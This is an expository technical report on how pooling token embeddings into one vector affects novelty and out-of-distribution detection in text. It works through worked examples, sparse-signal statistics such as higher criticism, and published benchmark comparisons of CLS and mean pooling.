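# Pooling strategies for embedding-based novelty detection in text: what the comparisons show

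## How a text becomes one vector and one novelty score

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether a new item resembles a collection of ordinary ones. For text, the collection might be a year of news articles or a medical chatbot's usual answers. The detector learns only from these reference texts, since nobody can supply examples of everything that might turn up later. It gives each new text a novelty score and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. Researchers also call the task anomaly detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and they call a text that resembles the reference collection in-distribution (ID). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) defines an OOD text as one whose probability under the distribution of normal texts falls below a small cut-off. Nobody knows that distribution for real language, so in practice a detector uses distance instead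 of probability. A language model turns the text into numbers, and the detector measures how far they are from the numbers for the reference texts.

A language model produces one vector, or list of numbers, per token, so a text of 500 tokens yields 500 vectors. Most distance measures compare texts using a single vector for each, so pooling merges the token vectors into one. Whether the pooled vector still reflects an oddity confined to three of the 500 tokens depends on the pooling rule, the model, and what the detector compares with what.

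### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. It assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a stack of layers, so every layer produces its own vector for every token. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others have 80 or more, and each vector typically contains several thousand numbers, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026). Early layers tend to capture low-level features and later ones more abstract features, so someone building a detector has to choose a layer as well as a pooling rule. Embedding models, which are designed to turn whole texts into vectors, often use the last layer, according to the survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*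 (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Attention mixes information between tokens. In an encoder such as BERT (released in 2018), it runs in both directions, so each token's vector can draw on the whole text. In a causal decoder, the design behind most models that generate text, a token's vector draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text.

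In a causal decoder, the vectors for the opening words are therefore the same whatever comes after them. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 sets of three sentences that share an opening. Two sentences in each set continue with similar meanings and the third does not. The researchers averaged the vectors of the shared opening only and checked whether the two similar sentences came out closer. They can't in a causal model, because the opening has the same vectors in all three sentences. After the researchers removed the one-way restriction from a small LLaMA model and retrained it to fill in hidden words, the similar sentences were clearly closer. In novelty detection, an odd word at position 400 of 600 leaves the first 399 vectors of a causal decoder unchanged, whereas in an encoder it may shift all 600 a little.

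A model first trained as a decoder may no longer use causal attention, which matters when interpreting benchmarks. Xiao and Fan (2026), in *TEXT-ADBENCH*, took their LLaMA and Mistral models from the LLM2Vec project. Presumably, every position in those models draws on the whole text, so the last token is no longer the only one that does, as it would be under causal attention.

### The pooling rules on four tokens

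Take a text of four tokens with two numbers each:

$$z_1=(1,2),\quad z_2=(2,1),\quad z_3=(6,1),\quad z_4=(1,0)$$

The third token is the odd one, with a 6 where the others have a 1 or a 2. (Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and an oddity seldom sits so neatly in one of them.) Zhang and colleagues write pooling as a weighted sum, $\bar z=\sum_i \alpha_i z_i$, in which the rule determines the weights $\alpha_i$. Element-wise max pooling does not quite fit that form, because it chooses a token afresh in every dimension. With $S$ for the number of tokens:

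| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-token (CLS) | $z_1$ | (1, 2) |
| Last-token (EOS) | $z_S$ | (1, 0) |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{S}\sum_i z_i$ | (2.5, 1) |
| Position-weighted mean | $\sum_i i\,z_i \,/\, \sum_i i$ | (2.7, 0.7) |
| Element-wise max | largest value in each dimension | (6, 2) |
| Attention, query (1, 0) | $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i$, with $\alpha=\mathrm{softmax}(\beta\, z_i^\top w)$ and $\beta=1$ | (5.86, 1) |
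| Attention, query (0, 1) | the same | (2.18, 1.46) |

First-token pooling is used with encoders such as BERT, which place a special token at the start of the input and use its vector to represent the whole text. Causal decoders usually use last-token pooling instead, often with an end-of-sequence marker as the final token. Neither result in the table reflects the 6, partly because the example leaves out attention. In a real model, attention has already mixed information from the other tokens into the pooled vector, but no formula gives in advance how much of an odd token that vector will retain.

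Mean pooling weights every token equally. The position-weighted mean gives later tokens more weight, because in a causal decoder their vectors reflect more of the text. BehnamGhader and colleagues compared pooling rules on 15 general embedding tasks and found that, with causal attention, both means beat last-token pooling. This casts doubt on the usual advice, recorded in *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024), to use mean pooling for models with two-way attention and last-token pooling for causal ones. Model builders also differ in their choices, none of which were designed for novelty detection. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) lists SGPT with a position-weighted mean, NV-Embed with the causal restriction removed and a learned pooling layer, and Qwen3 Embedding with causal attention and the last token.

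Element-wise max pooling keeps the 6 from the third token and takes the 2 from the first, so the resulting vector matches none of the tokens. Hazenoot and colleagues, who train classifiers to find a known concept in a sentence, say that averaging dilutes a signal that is active in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum strengthens it but is more sensitive to outliers. Max pooling also ignores unusually low values. If the third token were (−4, 1), just as far from its neighbours but in the other direction, the result would be (2, 2), the same as pooling the other three tokens without it.

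Attention pooling computes the weights from the text. It takes the dot product of each token vector with a trained query vector $w$, and the softmax function turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the best match; at $\beta=0$ they are all equal, which gives mean pooling. The third token gets 97% of the weight with the query (1, 0) but only 20% with (0, 1), less than the 25% it would get under equal weighting. The odd token keeps a large influence on the pooled vector if the query happens to point in the direction that makes it odd, but in the unsupervised case the query is trained without any anomalies.

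### Two distances

Once a text is a single vector, the detector needs a way to say how far out it lies. The Mahalanobis distance does this relative to the centre of the reference vectors:

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the reference vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The distance scales each deviation by the usual variation in that direction. Suppose the reference vectors centre on (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, and no correlation. The mean-pooled vector (2.5, 1) then scores 1.5/0.5 = 3, while (1, 2.5), which has the same Euclidean distance from the centre, scores only 1.5. Hofmann and colleagues describe a common method, which they credit to Ren and colleagues (2023). It averages the token vectors of each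 training text, fits $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to those averages, and scores a new text by the square of this distance for its own average.

The k-nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new vector to the $k$-th closest reference vector, so it doesn't require a centre. Xiao and Fan set $k=3$. If the three closest reference vectors are at distances 0.4, 0.9 and 1.3, the score is 1.3. This score and the Mahalanobis distance give different results when the reference texts form clusters. If half the reference texts are sports reports and half are market reports, a vector midway between the two clusters is close to the overall mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is low. But no reference text is near it, so its nearest-neighbour score is high.

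With either score, the reference vectors must be pooled by the same rule as the new text's vector, because the rule affects how the vectors are distributed. Averaged vectors from ordinary texts vary less than single-token vectors, and element-wise maxima are centred on a different point.

### Pool, then score, or the other way round

Xiao and Fan write their detector as $f(s)=h(\mathrm{Pooling}(M(s)))$, where the model $M$ produces the token vectors of the text $s$, pooling merges them into one vector, and the detector $h$ scores that vector. Most published comparisons use this "pool, then score" order.

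The reverse order is to score each token, then pool the scores. Each token's score is the distance of its vector from a reference set of token vectors, and a simple rule combines these distances into one number for the text. The maximum token score is the largest of these distances. Suppose ordinary tokens centre on (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 1 in both dimensions. The four tokens above then score 1, 1, 5 and 1, so the maximum token score is 5, while the average is 2. Changing the third token back to (−4, 1) leaves the maximum at 5.

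Element-wise max pooling and the maximum token score have similar names but work differently. Element-wise max pooling takes the largest raw value in each dimension before any token is compared with normal text, so it discards unusually low values. The maximum token score compares each token with normal text first and then takes the highest score, so it can detect a token that is unusual in any direction.

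Hofmann and colleagues construct an example in which averaging hides the difference between normal and anomalous texts. Each normal text has one token close to (1, 1) and one close to (−1, −1), while each anomalous text has one close to (−1, 1) and one close to (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can tell them apart. Scoring each token separately does distinguish them. With the standard deviation of 0.1 that Hofmann and colleagues used, the anomalous tokens have a Mahalanobis distance of about 14 from the mean of the normal tokens, around ten times the typical distance for a normal token. Since every token in the anomalous text is unusual, the example shows that averaging can hide an anomaly when unusual tokens cancel each other out, as well as when normal tokens dilute them.

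Scoring tokens separately, however, can give ordinary texts high novelty scores, because rare names, odd spellings and strings of digits can all be far from the reference. A long text is more likely to contain one.

### AUROC and FPR95

Nearly every comparison uses AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC requires no threshold and is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ID text. Chance is 50% and perfect ranking is 100%. A value below 50% means that the detector tends to give ID texts higher novelty scores than OOD texts.

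FPR95 is the error rate on one class when the threshold is set so that the detector gets 95% of the other class right, so lower is better. Papers differ on which class they hold at 95%, and some call the figure FAR95. Hofmann and colleagues choose the threshold that lets 95% of in-distribution (ID) texts pass, so their FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts that also pass. Others set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD texts, and report the share of ID texts that it wrongly flags.

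The two conventions can give very different figures. For example, if 45 of 100 ordinary texts score 1, 50 score 3 and 5 score 9, while 10 of 100 OOD texts score 2 and 90 score 6, the AUROC is 90%. A threshold that lets 95 of the ordinary texts pass lies between 3 and 6, and the detector then misses 10% of the OOD texts. Catching at least 95 of the OOD texts requires a threshold between 1 and 2, which flags 55% of the ordinary texts. The FPR95 is therefore 10% or 55% depending on the convention, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same one.

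### A recipe and a wrong dose

Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a news-summarising model that receives a cooking recipe. The vocabulary is different, as is the grammar (commands and quantities instead of reported events), and nearly every token vector moves away from its usual region. In a diffuse shift like this, every part of the text gives a pooling rule some evidence of novelty, even if no single token is remarkable.

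Suppose a 600-token medical answer about a common drug is ordinary in tone, structure and advice, except that one sentence has 500 mg where it should have 50 mg. This localized anomaly directly affects only one or two token vectors, though attention may spread some of its effect to others. The rest of the text is as normal as any in the reference collection.

The anomalies in benchmarks are largely texts of a different kind from the normal ones. Xiao and Fan build most of their test sets from classification data by declaring some classes normal and others anomalous: for-sale notices among posts from other newsgroups, spam among ordinary text messages, abstracts from other sciences among psychology abstracts. A good AUROC on such data shows that a pooling rule preserves the difference between kinds of text. The same rule could erase a small difference within one kind of text, such as a wrong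 dose, without changing the AUROC.

The dose also shows that a novelty score measures unfamiliarity, not error. "500 mg" is a common string in medical writing, so unless the vector for that number reflects the drug it belongs to, it won't look new under any pooling method. A correct sentence about a drug released last month may well score higher. Hofmann and colleagues similarly distinguish OOD detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, from hallucination detection, which often looks for prompts that a model is unlikely to answer truthfully. The two overlap in practice. Hofmann and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that a summariser trained on BBC articles commonly produced "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary when given CNN articles.

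## The arithmetic of averaging a few unusual tokens

In the 600-token medical answer with the wrong dose, one or two tokens are odd and the rest are ordinary. Averaging shrinks the odd tokens' contribution, but it also reduces the random variation from the ordinary ones, which makes a small deviation easier to notice. If the tokens are independent, a little algebra shows which effect is larger.

### Five odd tokens in a growing text

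Give each of the $n$ tokens in a text a novelty score. The scores of ordinary tokens vary around their average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and no token's score depends on any other's. In an anomalous text, $k$ of the tokens score higher than usual by an amount $\delta$, so the mean score of the text rises by $k\delta/n$. The mean of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. Measured in units of that noise, the rise is

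$$\text{separation}=\frac{k\delta/n}{\sigma/\sqrt n}=\frac{k\delta}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

As the text grows, the rise shrinks as $1/n$ but the noise shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, so a text four times as long has half the separation.

Suppose that five tokens score 4σ above the ordinary average, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that the threshold flags 5% of ordinary texts, which puts it 1.645 standard errors above the ordinary mean. In a 50-token text, the five tokens raise the mean by 20/√50 = 2.83 standard errors, and the detector catches 88% of the anomalous texts. At 500 tokens the shift is 0.89 standard errors and the detector catches 23%. At 5,000 tokens the shift is 0.28 and it catches 9%, only slightly more than the 5% it would catch by flagging texts at random. The corresponding AUROCs are 98%, 74% and 58%.

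The maximum token score degrades much less with length. Its threshold has to rise because a longer text gives ordinary tokens more chances to produce an extreme score, but the rise is slow: 3.1σ at 50 tokens, 3.7σ at 500 and 4.3σ at 5,000. The detector misses an anomalous text only if all five odd tokens stay below the threshold. At 500 tokens, each has a 39% chance of staying below it, and the chance that all five do is below 1%.

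Now suppose that every token scores 0.2σ too high, as might happen when the style of a text is slightly unfamiliar. The separation of the mean is then $0.2\sqrt n$, so it grows with length. At 500 tokens it is 4.5, and a detector that uses the mean catches 99.8% of the anomalous texts. One that uses the maximum token score catches 10.5%, because adding 0.2σ to every token makes it only slightly more likely that one of them passes 3.7σ.

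| Tokens | Five tokens +4σ: mean | Five tokens +4σ: maximum | All tokens +0.2σ: mean | All tokens +0.2σ: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88% | 100% | 41% | 9% |
| 500 | 23% | 99% | 99.8% | 10.5% |
| 5,000 | 9% | 92% | 100% | 12% |

These illustrative detection rates were calculated for this report from the assumptions above, not measured in an experiment, and they depend heavily on the choice of 4σ. If the five tokens score only 2σ too high, the maximum catches 24% of the anomalous texts at 500 tokens and the mean catches 12%. The maximum does well when at least one unusual token scores higher than any token an ordinary text of that length is likely to contain.

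With mean pooling, detection depends on the number of odd tokens relative to $\sqrt n$. Keeping the 88% detection rate takes 5 odd tokens in 50, about 16 in 500 and 50 in 5,000, so the required share falls from 10% to 1% while the required number rises tenfold. A wrong dose takes up the same number of tokens however long the text is, so mean pooling will eventually miss it as the text gets longer.

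### Sparse signals and higher criticism

Statisticians know this as the problem of detecting a sparse signal. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) gives the example of a covert radio transmission that slightly raises the power at a few unknown frequencies. Their model has $n$ independent scores with a standard deviation of 1. Either all are ordinary, or a small unknown share comes from a distribution with a higher mean. The task is to tell which case holds, without necessarily finding the shifted scores.

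The theory describes how rare and how large the shifts are with two numbers. The share of shifted scores is $n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means a rarer signal, and each shift has size $\sqrt{2r\ln n}$. The factor $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ is roughly the largest value that $n$ ordinary scores will produce, so with $r<1$ the typical shifted score doesn't stand out from the ordinary extremes. The statistician Yuri Ingster found the exact line between possible and impossible detection, which Donoho and Jin restate as

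$$\rho^*(\beta)=\begin{cases}\beta-\tfrac12, & \tfrac12<\beta\le\tfrac34\\[2pt](1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2, & \tfrac34<\beta<1\end{cases}$$

When $r$ is above $\rho^*(\beta)$, the best possible test makes almost no errors once $n$ is large enough. Below it, every test fails.

When $\beta>\tfrac12$, fewer than $\sqrt n$ scores are shifted, and the mean has trouble detecting the shift. Donoho and Jin prove a similar result for Fisher's method, a classical way to combine many tests by adding the logarithms of their p-values. A p-value here is the chance that an ordinary token would score at least as high. When fewer than $\sqrt n$ scores are shifted, each by at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, Fisher's method can't separate the two cases even as $n$ goes to infinity. Taking logarithms gives extreme tokens more weight than a plain average does, but the ordinary tokens still obscure them.

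The boundary for the maximum is $(1-\sqrt{1-\beta})^2$ throughout the range of $\beta$. The maximum matches the best possible test when $\beta\ge\tfrac34$, or no more than about $n^{1/4}$ tokens are odd, and falls short between $n^{1/4}$ and $n^{1/2}$. For a text of 500 tokens, these limits are roughly 5 and 22. The maximum therefore suits detecting a wrong number, but it is less suited to an odd sentence of 15 mildly unusual tokens because it ignores useful evidence from all but the highest-scoring token.

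Higher criticism is a test for that middle range. The name comes from John Tukey, who told a story about a psychologist delighted to find 11 significant results among 250 tests at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's remedy was to compare the share of significant results with the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin do so at every significance level $\alpha$ up to some limit $\alpha_0$ and keep the largest discrepancy:

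$$HC^*=\max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0}\frac{\sqrt n\,\big[(\text{share significant at }\alpha)-\alpha\big]}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}$$

If four tokens in a 500-token text score so high that only one ordinary token in 1,000 would match them, that is well above the 0.5 tokens expected by chance. The discrepancy, in standard deviations, is √500 × (0.008 − 0.001)/√(0.001 × 0.999), or about 5. Tukey regarded a value of 2 or more at a single level as a sign of something real.

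Searching over levels matters because the most informative level can be higher than the shift itself. Donoho and Jin show that for weak signals ($r<\tfrac14$) it is twice the size of the shift. If odd tokens score 1.5σ too high on average, half of them exceed 1.5σ, but so does one ordinary token in 15. At 3σ, only one odd token in 15 remains, against one ordinary token in about 740, so an odd token is about 50 times as likely as an ordinary one to exceed that level. Higher criticism finds this level without requiring the size or number of the shifts as input, and Donoho and Jin prove that it succeeds wherever the best possible test would.

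These results apply in the limit of very large $n$, and texts are short by that standard. For five odd tokens in 500, the boundary corresponds to a shift of about 1.7σ. A 2σ shift is well past it, yet the maximum caught only 24% in the calculation above. Donoho and Jin give a similar example, a signal at $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $r=0.05$ that is detectable in theory. Even with ten billion observations, its expected effect at the most informative level is slightly below the approximate critical value.

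Kashtan and Kipnis (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, use higher criticism to test whether a person has changed a few sentences in an article written by a language model. Their method scores each sentence by its log-perplexity, the average surprise per token under a second language model, GPT-2. It converts each score to a p-value by comparing the sentence with others of the same length that the first model wrote. It then computes higher criticism over the smallest quarter of the p-values and, if the result passes a threshold, lists the sentences that contributed most as suspected edits. The method therefore averages within a sentence, where an edit affects many tokens, and uses a sparse-signal test across sentences. It is of little use on very short sentences, and they exclude those of about ten tokens or fewer.

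That method computes its scores from word probabilities instead of embeddings, but one of its premises also applies to pooling. Kashtan and Kipnis, citing earlier theory, say that no lower-dimensional representation captures signals that are rare, weak and of unknown sparsity. If so, a detector that compresses a text into one vector before looking for oddities loses some of the signal, and no choice of distance can fully recover it.

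### Rare names and shared topics

The calculations so far overstate how well the maximum token score performs, because they leave out the rare names and digits that score high in ordinary texts. If one ordinary token in 200 is of this kind and scores 4σ above the rest, as the five odd tokens do, an ordinary text of 500 tokens contains two or three of them on average. Keeping false alarms at 5% then requires raising the threshold for the maximum from 3.7σ to about 6σ, which lowers its detection rate from 99% to 14%. The mean's detection rate falls only slightly, to about 22%. A few harmless tokens are therefore enough to reverse the ranking, and the advantage of the maximum depends on token scores that distinguish rare names from anomalies.

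The mean suffers more from a different feature of real text. Tokens in one text share a topic, an author and a format, so their scores tend to be high or low together. If any two token scores in a text have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term vanishes as the text grows. With $\rho=0.05$, a correlation that would be hard to see in a scatter plot, the noise of the mean at 500 tokens is 0.228σ, compared with 0.045σ if the tokens were independent. However long the text, the noise never falls below 0.224σ, which is the noise of a mean over 20 independent tokens.

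With the noise at that floor, the separation of the five odd tokens falls almost in proportion to $1/n$. It is 1.52 at 50 tokens, 0.18 at 500 and 0.018 at 5,000, with detection rates of 45%, 7% and 5%. The detection rate for the diffuse shift at 500 tokens also falls, from 99.8% to 22%, and adding tokens no longer helps, because a uniform rise of 0.2σ looks much like ordinary variation between topics. The maximum is barely affected and still catches about 99% of the localized anomalies at 500 tokens.

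This calculation assumes that distant tokens are as strongly correlated as neighbours, which describes a shared topic fairly well but local phrasing poorly. If the correlation fades within a few words, the noise still shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, but the text behaves as if it had fewer tokens. Kashtan and Kipnis report that short-range dependence hardly affects the critical values of higher criticism, while other kinds of dependence can weaken the test. They therefore recommend setting the threshold from complete ordinary documents when enough are available, and the same advice makes sense for the mean and the maximum.

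### One direction among 768

Pooling the vectors before computing a distance adds a difficulty that doesn't appear with single scores. The standard BERT model produces vectors of 768 numbers. Suppose the odd tokens shift the averaged vector in one direction by 2.83 standard deviations of the ordinary averages, as in the 50-token example. If that direction were known, a detector could measure along it and catch 88% of the anomalous texts.

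A novelty detector isn't given the anomaly's direction in advance. The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared, scaled deviations from all 768 directions. For ordinary texts with normally distributed vectors, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 768 and a standard deviation of √(2 × 768), or about 39. The anomaly adds 2.83² = 8 to the sum, which is 0.2 standard deviations. For a 50-token text, the detection rate falls from 88% when the direction is known to about 7.5% when it isn't.

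Scoring each token separately doesn't avoid the problem. The δ of 4σ in the first calculation was a shift in a token's score. If that score is a squared Mahalanobis distance in 768 dimensions, a shift of four standard deviations adds about 157 to the sum. To produce it, the token's vector has to move √157, or about 12.5 standard deviations, in a single direction. Moving the vector four standard deviations would add only 16 to the sum, or 0.4 standard deviations of the score.

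The order of scoring and averaging still makes a large difference. If the vectors of five tokens all move by 12.5 standard deviations in the same direction, a detector that scores each token and then averages the scores gives the earlier separations of 2.83 at 50 tokens, 0.89 at 500 and 0.28 at 5,000. If it instead averages the vectors and then computes the squared distance, the anomaly adds 3,920/$n$ to a score whose standard deviation is 39, so the separations are 2.0, 0.2 and 0.02. These are inversely proportional to $n$, even though the tokens are independent, because the detector squares a deviation that averaging has already shrunk. If the five vectors move in unrelated directions, averaging the vectors gives separations five times smaller still.

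Real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others, so a detector can reduce the noise by keeping only the directions in which the reference texts vary most. This helps if an unusual token shifts the embedding along those directions, but the token may shift it along others instead.

### When attention spreads the anomaly

All these formulas treat the tokens as separate measurements, but attention in a language model mixes information between tokens. An anomaly confined to a few words of the text can therefore partly spread to the vectors of other tokens.

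Attention can change the outcome by spreading even a little of the odd tokens' signal to the rest of the text. If the five odd tokens in a 500-token text also raised each of the other 495 scores by 0.1σ, the mean would detect 93% of the anomalous texts instead of 23%, assuming independent noise. Attention can also blend an odd token with its ordinary neighbours until its vector looks ordinary too. A single position, such as BERT's first token, could carry nearly all the evidence or none of it. The dilution formula can't predict which of these happens, because that depends on what the model learned to copy.

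Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, looked at what averaging loses in real encoders. Their starting point is that two texts can have quite different token vectors and yet nearly the same average, as in the two-token example by Hofmann and colleagues. They measure this for a pair of texts with a quantity named SOCM, short for second-order collapse by mean pooling:

$$\text{SOCM}=(1-d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

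Here $d_\mu$ is the distance between the two averages and $d_\Sigma$ is the distance between the two covariances, which describe how the token vectors spread around their average. Hara and colleagues scale both distances to between 0 and 1. SOCM is high when the averages are close but the spreads differ, so that pooling hides a difference between the sets of token vectors. It is low when the averages already differ, or when the spreads are alike and pooling loses little.

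The study computed SOCM, where lower is better, for all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 sampled Wikipedia texts. It used four pretrained models and eight embedding models derived from them by contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Plain BERT averaged 0.396, while E5 and GTE, two embedding models built on it, averaged 0.029 and 0.018. For a sentence about a Virginia Woolf novel and one about a man's birth in Charlottetown, SOCM was 0.618 in BERT and 0.024 in GTE. The embedding models generally scored better than their base models, both on the Wikipedia texts and on a second dataset of web passages. However, all-MiniLM-L12-v2 scored 0.313 on the Wikipedia texts, worse than the 0.242 of the MiniLM model it came from, and nomic-embed-text also scored slightly worse than its base model on the web passages.

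Hara and colleagues attribute the low SOCM values to concentration. In the later layers of GTE, the token vectors of a text lie close to their average, and their spread relative to the length of that average approaches zero in the final layers. They prove that when this relative spread is small, SOCM must be small too. They measured a similar concentrating effect from attention in BERT and GTE, but the two models differ in how much of each token's earlier variation survives when a layer adds its output to its input. They suggest that contrastive training encourages this concentration because the training loss depends only on the averaged vector, which favors putting useful information where averaging will keep it. Across the twelve models, lower SOCM went with better scores on a benchmark of 41 embedding tasks (a rank correlation of −0.68), though several of those models share the same base.

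For whole texts on different subjects, this is good evidence that an average from a contrastively trained encoder loses little of what its token vectors contain. It is weaker evidence when the novelty is a single odd token, such as a wrong dose. Near-identical token vectors give a low SOCM whether attention has spread the odd token's trace over the whole text or training has removed it as irrelevant to the subject. The average keeps the trace in the first case, but no pooling rule applied to that layer can recover it in the second.

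SOCM is also insensitive, by construction, to changes in a few tokens. Suppose a text's token vectors are all identical, and in a copy one token in 100 has moved at right angles to the rest by the full length of the average vector. The two averages differ by only 1% of that length, so pooling hides most of a very large change. But SOCM for this pair is about 0.0025, far below GTE's average, because 99% of the token vectors are the same in both texts. A low SOCM therefore doesn't show that mean pooling preserves localized anomalies. Hara and colleagues compared different texts and did not test an ordinary text against a copy with a few altered tokens.

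### How far the pooled vector can move

A theorem that includes attention comes from Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025), in *Pool Me Wisely*. They take a model with one attention layer and change its input by a total amount of at most $\epsilon$. They then prove an upper limit on how far the pooled vector can move. The limit is $\epsilon$ times a constant that depends on the model, times a factor that depends on the pooling rule:

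| Pooling rule | Factor | 500 tokens, 768 dimensions | 5,000 tokens, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| One fixed token (first or last) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | $\sqrt n$ | 22 | 71 |
| Element-wise max | $\sqrt{\min(n,d)}$ | 22 | 28 |

Ennadir and colleagues conclude that mean pooling smooths out small variations and suits tasks that depend on the whole input, while pooling rules with larger factors suit tasks that depend on local detail. Their measurements match the ordering of these factors at the extremes. When they added random noise to the inputs, sum-pooled vectors moved a great deal and mean-pooled vectors stayed stable.

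The theorem is a weaker guide to novelty detection than the table suggests. A large upper limit doesn't mean the pooled vector will move far. The model constant also includes an attention term that grows in proportion to $n$, so for long texts the complete limit for mean pooling grows roughly as $\sqrt n$. The theorem therefore allows a comparison between rules at a given length, but it doesn't prove that averages become less sensitive as texts get longer.

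That comparison still ignores the ordinary variation between texts. Sensitivity helps detection only if an anomaly moves the vector more than that variation does. For example, the sum of 500 token vectors is 500 times their mean, and the theorem's limit for the sum is 500 times as high. But the ordinary variation is also 500 times as large, so a Mahalanobis detector gives every text exactly the same score whether it is fitted to the sums or the means.

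The theorem also measures a change by its total size, regardless of how many tokens share it. Mean pooling reaches its limit when every token vector shifts equally in the same direction. If only $k$ of them shift this way, the average moves by $\sqrt{k/n}$ of the limit, or a tenth of it for five tokens in 500. Mean pooling therefore dilutes localized anomalies more than the factor $1/\sqrt n$ implies, unless attention spreads the change first. The theorem does not cover the maximum token score.

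Ennadir and colleagues also compared the pooling rules on labelled tasks by training a small layer on top of frozen models. With Mistral-7B, mean pooling reached 88% accuracy on a banking classification dataset, against 75% for both the last token and element-wise max. When the task was to predict the next token of a story, the correct token was among the top ten predictions 90% of the time with the last token, but only 61% with the mean. The evidence for the next token is concentrated at a known position, and averaging loses much of it. Novelty detection faces the same loss, but the position of the relevant evidence isn't known in advance.

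One test of input length used a sentence-completion task with inputs cut to between 16 and 128 tokens. Mean pooling scored higher than last-token pooling at 16 tokens (0.50 against 0.45) and at 32, the same at 64, and slightly lower at 128 (0.77 against 0.78). Element-wise max pooling scored lower than mean pooling at every length. The task was to match a passage to its correct ending, so the relevant evidence could be anywhere in the passage, and shortening the input removed some of it.

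## First token against token average in fine-tuned classifiers

In the early 2020s, research on novelty detection for text usually started from a classifier. Researchers fine-tuned an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, training it further on labelled examples until it could sort texts into known classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. The classifier based its decision on the vector of the first token (CLS), so the novelty detector used that vector too. Researchers don't seem to have tested the average of all token vectors as a replacement until 2022.

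### The CLS vector as the default

Dialogue systems have to recognise requests that they can't handle. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned encoders on three collections of user requests labelled by intent. They scored each new request by its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes. Using one mean per class suits clustered reference texts, but it requires labels. On CLINC150, a collection of short requests with 150 known intents, RoBERTa reached an AUROC of 98.4% with this distance and 97.1% with the classifier's own confidence as the score.

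Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, used the same distance but changed the fine-tuning, adding a loss that pulls the CLS vectors of one class together and pushes those of different classes apart by at least a margin. With the large version of RoBERTa, the average FAR95 (here the share of OOD texts that the detector misses) fell from 7.3% to 1.7%. The task was much harder when they held out one class of a dataset as the novelty, and no method reached an AUROC of 80%.

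RoBERTa's classification head passes the CLS vector through an extra layer before assigning a class, so "the CLS vector" in this work can mean the vector before or after that layer. Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, read it before the layer and note that Zhou and colleagues read it after. This choice can matter as much as changing the pooling rule. With newsgroup posts as the normal texts and sentence pairs from a reasoning dataset (RTE) as the OOD texts, Uppaal and colleagues measured an error rate of 28.5% before the layer and 37.3% after it.

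Newer methods have replaced the last-layer CLS vector. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) lists nearest-neighbour distances, averages over tokens and layers, and detectors for summarisation and translation models. By 2026, averaged token vectors with a Mahalanobis distance had become a baseline, which Hofmann and colleagues tried to beat with attention pooling. The classifier studies are still useful because one of them changed the pooling rule while keeping the model and the distance measure fixed.

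### Averaging over tokens, layers, or both

*Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) reports tests on RoBERTa-base, a twelve-layer model, fine-tuned separately on each of four datasets: SST-2 (short film reviews), IMDB (long film reviews), TREC-10 (questions) and 20 Newsgroups (posts on 20 topics). The out-of-distribution texts came from those of the four datasets with a different task, and from four other collections of translation and reasoning data. Every detector used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, and only the vector varied. It was either CLS or the average of all tokens, taken from the last layer or averaged over all twelve. Each entry below gives AUROC and then FAR95, in per cent, averaged over five random seeds.

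| Fine-tuned on | CLS, last layer | Token mean, last layer | CLS, all layers | Token mean, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.88 / 48.82 | 93.14 / 41.24 | 93.93 / 34.73 | 97.75 / 10.67 |
| IMDB | 99.19 / 2.86 | 99.67 / 1.09 | 99.53 / 1.35 | 99.87 / 0.21 |
| TREC-10 | 99.12 / 2.25 | 98.29 / 2.88 | 99.33 / 1.29 | 99.66 / 0.23 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 96.75 / 15.75 | 97.07 / 14.07 | 96.73 / 15.67 | 99.70 / 1.35 |
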